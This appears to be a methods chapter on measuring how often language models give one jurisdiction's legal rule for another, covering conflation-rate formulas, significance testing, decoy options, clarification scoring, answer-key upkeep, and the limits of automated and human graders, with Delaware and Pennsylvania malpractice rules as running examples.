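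A contradictory document can be a genuine text from the wrong jurisdiction or an altered text from the right one. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses altered texts, changing dates or the boundaries of a rule to make a wrong answer seem plausible without stating it. This tests whether a model resists misleading material. A genuine text from the wrong jurisdiction is a better test for conflation, because a model that follows an altered copy of Delaware's statute is still applying what appears to be Delaware law. The tester should also run the question with the correct document alone and with both documents together.

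### Checking knowledge and adding a reminder

To find out whether the model knows the right rule, the tester asks about each rule directly in a new conversation, for example, "When does Pennsylvania require a certificate of merit?" The direct question should cover the same rule as the test question and offer no answer options. Asking it five times and requiring at least four correct answers would exclude most lucky guesses.

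The tester can then divide the errors by whether the model knew both rules, only the misplaced one, only the right one, or neither. Errors in the first group are the best evidence of a scope-tracking failure. That group will mostly contain well-known rules, so a low error rate there may not hold for obscure ones.

Next, the tester repeats the questions, adding one sentence to each, such as "Check which place, date and court this question concerns." This includes questions where the familiar rule is correct, because otherwise a model that merely switched to a different default rule could appear to have improved. A third run with an unrelated reminder of about the same length, such as one to check the arithmetic, would show whether any request for care has the same effect.

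Huang and colleagues gave every model the same cases with and without their reminders, so the answers can be compared case by case. A tester who does this should report how many answers the reminder corrected and how many it spoiled. A net gain of twelve correct answers could mean twelve corrected and none spoiled, or forty corrected and twenty-eight spoiled, and the second result would be much less reassuring.

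### The conflation rate and related measures

Let a(q, s) be the correct answer to question q in scope s. A wrong answer *matches* another scope if it equals a(q, t) for some other scope t in the set. If N is the number of answers, W the number of wrong ones and M the number of wrong ones that match another scope, then

conflation rate = M ÷ N

share of errors that match = M ÷ W

The conflation rate estimates how often a user would receive another scope's rule. The share of errors that are conflations can be high even for a model that makes very few errors. N should include only questions whose answer differs between scopes. If the answer is the same in every scope, a wrong answer can't match another scope's rule, so those errors need a separate count.

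Blended answers also need their own count, because a blend equals no single scope's answer. The conflation rate therefore understates conflation as a whole.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers to four-option questions about procedure in three courts. 60 are wrong, and 45 of those match another court's rule. The conflation rate is 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5%, and the share of errors that match another court's rule is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. A *replacement table* shows, for each court, which other court's rules the model gave instead. The numbers below are invented.

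| Court asked about | Delaware state rule given | Federal rule given | Pennsylvania rule given | Decoy chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware state court | – | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Federal court in Delaware | 14 | – | 3 | 5 |
| Pennsylvania state court | 5 | 3 | – | 5 |

This model gave Pennsylvania's rule for Delaware 16 times but made the reverse mistake only 5 times, which suggests a bias toward the larger state.

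The 14 answers that gave the state rule for federal court are harder to interpret because Delaware's federal court also required the expert's affidavit before *Berk*. The model may have used the federal court's own outdated rule. Feng had the same difficulty with some Medicaid limits. The tester can list every scope an answer matches, or add questions on which the state rule and the old federal rule differ.

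### Is the excess more than noise?

A share of 75% is not strong evidence that the model mixes up courts, because guessing would also produce many matches. Two of the three wrong options in each question are right in another court. If the model picked among the wrong options at random, about two thirds of its 60 errors, or 40, would match. The actual count was 45, only 5 more than that.

Chance alone could easily produce an excess of 5. With W errors that each have a probability p of matching, the number of matches typically varies around its average by

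√(W × p × (1 − p)) = √(60 × ⅔ × ⅓) ≈ 3.7

The excess is about 1.4 times this standard deviation. By an exact binomial calculation, random guessing would produce 45 or more matches 11% of the time. The tester would need at least 47 matches to meet the usual 5% standard. A test four times as large with the same proportions would have 240 errors and 180 matches, against 160 expected. That excess of 20 would be 2.7 standard deviations, and random guessing would produce one at least as large well under 1% of the time.

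These calculations assume that the wrong options are equally tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, so more accurate models may prefer them. If a guessing model picks the decoy only half as often as each of the other wrong options, random errors would produce 48 matches (60 × 2 ÷ 2.5), which is more than the 45 observed, so the excess disappears. If the decoy is obviously false, every error will match another court even when the model knows nothing about any of the courts.

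One remedy is to use more and better decoys. Another is to ask for the number without listing options, because a guess is then less likely to be correct. Guesses of round numbers such as thirty days will still be correct by accident.

The calculation also treats the 60 errors as independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer to one question five times, those five answers contain little more information than one. Wang and Suresh dealt with this by *bootstrapping* whole groups of answers, keeping each pair of English and Chinese answers together. A tester can do the same by drawing matched sets at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, then recalculating the excess. After several thousand repetitions (Wang and Suresh used 5,000), the spread of the results shows how much the excess depends on a few sets.

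The excess is useful only for identifying the cause of the 45 wrong answers. Even if the excess is small, those answers can still do harm, because a Delaware patient who is given Pennsylvania's deadline is equally misled whether the model confused the two states or guessed.

### Scoring questions and stated assumptions

A model that always asks where the user lives would have a conflation rate of zero but would be very frustrating to use. The tester should therefore count clarification requests separately, both for questions that omit the scope and for questions that state it. Clarification is usually unnecessary when the question states the scope.

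Taranukhin and Shwartz label each response with one or more of six acts: answering, narrowing the claim, asking, warning, abstaining and correcting a false premise. The tester compares these labels with the ones a good response should have. Under their scheme, a response that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit, and one that asks a useful question but also overclaims gets only limited credit.

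A model's clarifying question can be good or bad. In *LexPilot*, Zhang and colleagues required models to ask a question and gave them up to two attempts. A consultation counted as a success if at least one question was relevant to the main issue and answerable from the facts of the case. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed in about 26% of consultations. Requiring a question measures whether a model can ask a good one, but not whether it would choose to ask, so a tester should run the prompts with and without the requirement. If the model asks a good question, the tester can supply the missing court and score the next answer as usual.

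When an answer states its assumption, the tester should record which scope the model assumed and whether the rule is right for that scope. "Assuming you are in Pennsylvania state court, you have sixty days" is accurate even if the patient is in Delaware, and should not count toward the conflation rate. The tester should count answers that give sixty days without naming a state separately, as silent assumptions.

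The system prompt can determine these results. One answering prompt in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) instructs the model to default to Swiss law when the jurisdiction is unspecified. A model with that prompt will assume Swiss law because it was instructed to, so the tester should publish the prompt with the scores.

### Answer keys, wording and filters

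Answer keys can become outdated when the law changes. After *Berk*, a tester using a key written in December 2025 would have marked correct answers about Delaware's federal court as wrong. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend storing the version of each source that was in force on the date of the question. When the law changes, the tester keeps the old question with its date and adds a new one.

Answer keys can also be wrong from the start, as Afane and colleagues found when they checked an official survey of state unemployment laws. The gaps varied by state, and in Michigan the survey had missed nine provisions, about 29% of the questions for that state. Some apparent errors arose because the survey included regulations and agency interpretations while the AI system searched only statutes. A key should specify which sources count and whether an expired rule that still appears in the code counts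 as current law.

A question's wording can reveal the jurisdiction even when the tester means to hide it. "Certificate of merit" points to Pennsylvania, so a neutral question should say "expert's statement". To check for this problem, testers can delete the place name from every question and run the test again. If the model still picks the right state more often than its default would explain, the remaining wording is revealing the state.

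The answer options can also leak information. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose answers without seeing the questions. It got 41% right on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where guessing would get 10%. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for questions that can be answered this way by giving three strong models only the options and taking a majority vote. In a matched set, each real rule is the right answer in one version, so the options can't reveal which state's rule is correct, but they can reveal which option is the decoy.

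Using models to filter test questions distorts the results. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that models agreed on, which hides errors. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that models failed, which makes errors look more common. Lawyers should decide which questions are sound. If a tester must use models to save time, lawyers should also review a random sample of the rejected questions, and the tester should report the error rate on that sample.

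### Graders and answer formats

Free-text answers need grading, and an automated grader may make the same error it is supposed to detect. For example, a grader that applies a sixty-day limit to every state will mark the Pennsylvania answer correct for Delaware. Wang and Suresh used human annotators partly because a model might apply its own default country when grading.

Adding automated graders helps less than it seems to. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders. The researchers suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that graders share.

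An automated grader that agrees well with human reviewers on one kind of answer may agree less well on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, the correlation between the automated grader and human reviewers on whether the result was correct was 0.76 for answers written by people but 0.62 for answers written by models. A test for conflation grades only answers written by models, so the lower correlation is the relevant one.

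Graders are more accurate when they can see the correct answer. On a set of math problems, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true marks was 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) when it compared each answer with a reference, but 0.72 when it judged correctness without one. Legal answers are harder to compare than mathematical ones, but the tester can still avoid relying on the grader's knowledge of law by giving it the correct answer for every scope in the set and asking which one the response matches, instead of whether the response is right.

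The direction of a grader's mistakes matters too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the automated grader wrongly failed 10.8% of answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. A grader this strict would add errors that match no other scope, which would lower the share of errors that do. A grader that shares the model's default would pass conflated answers and lower the measured conflation rate. The tester can check how often this happens by planting a few dozen answers copied from other scopes and counting how many the grader catches. Vals AI compared its chosen grader with the majority view of three lawyers on 341 grading items and found that it wrongly passed 5.6% and wrongly failed 7.0%.

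Human graders also disagree, especially about partial credit. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners gave the same essay 1, 7 and 8 points, while three models gave it 5.5 or 6. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the essay left out the decisive section of the code. Asking graders only which scope's rule an answer states should leave them less room to disagree.

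Multiple-choice questions avoid most grading problems, but they can't reveal a blended rule that isn't among the options. The format can also change the mix of errors. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about changing preferences in both free-text and multiple-choice formats. Accuracy was nearly the same, but an old preference accounted for 82.1% of the wrong free-text answers and 29.4% of the wrong multiple-choice answers.

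*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. The best scored 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness in free text. The two scores measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. The models ranked in almost the same order in both formats, which suggests that multiple choice is adequate for comparing models but not for estimating how often users get a wrong rule.

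To catch blends, the tester can ask for free-text answers and split each one into parts, such as the name of the document, the deadline and the required attachments. The grader then records which scopes each part is correct in. If a model tells the Delaware patient to file a certificate of merit within sixty days with the expert's curriculum vitae attached, the name and deadline match Pennsylvania, but the attachment matches Delaware. If Pennsylvania doesn't require the attachment, no single scope matches all three parts, and the answer counts as a blend.
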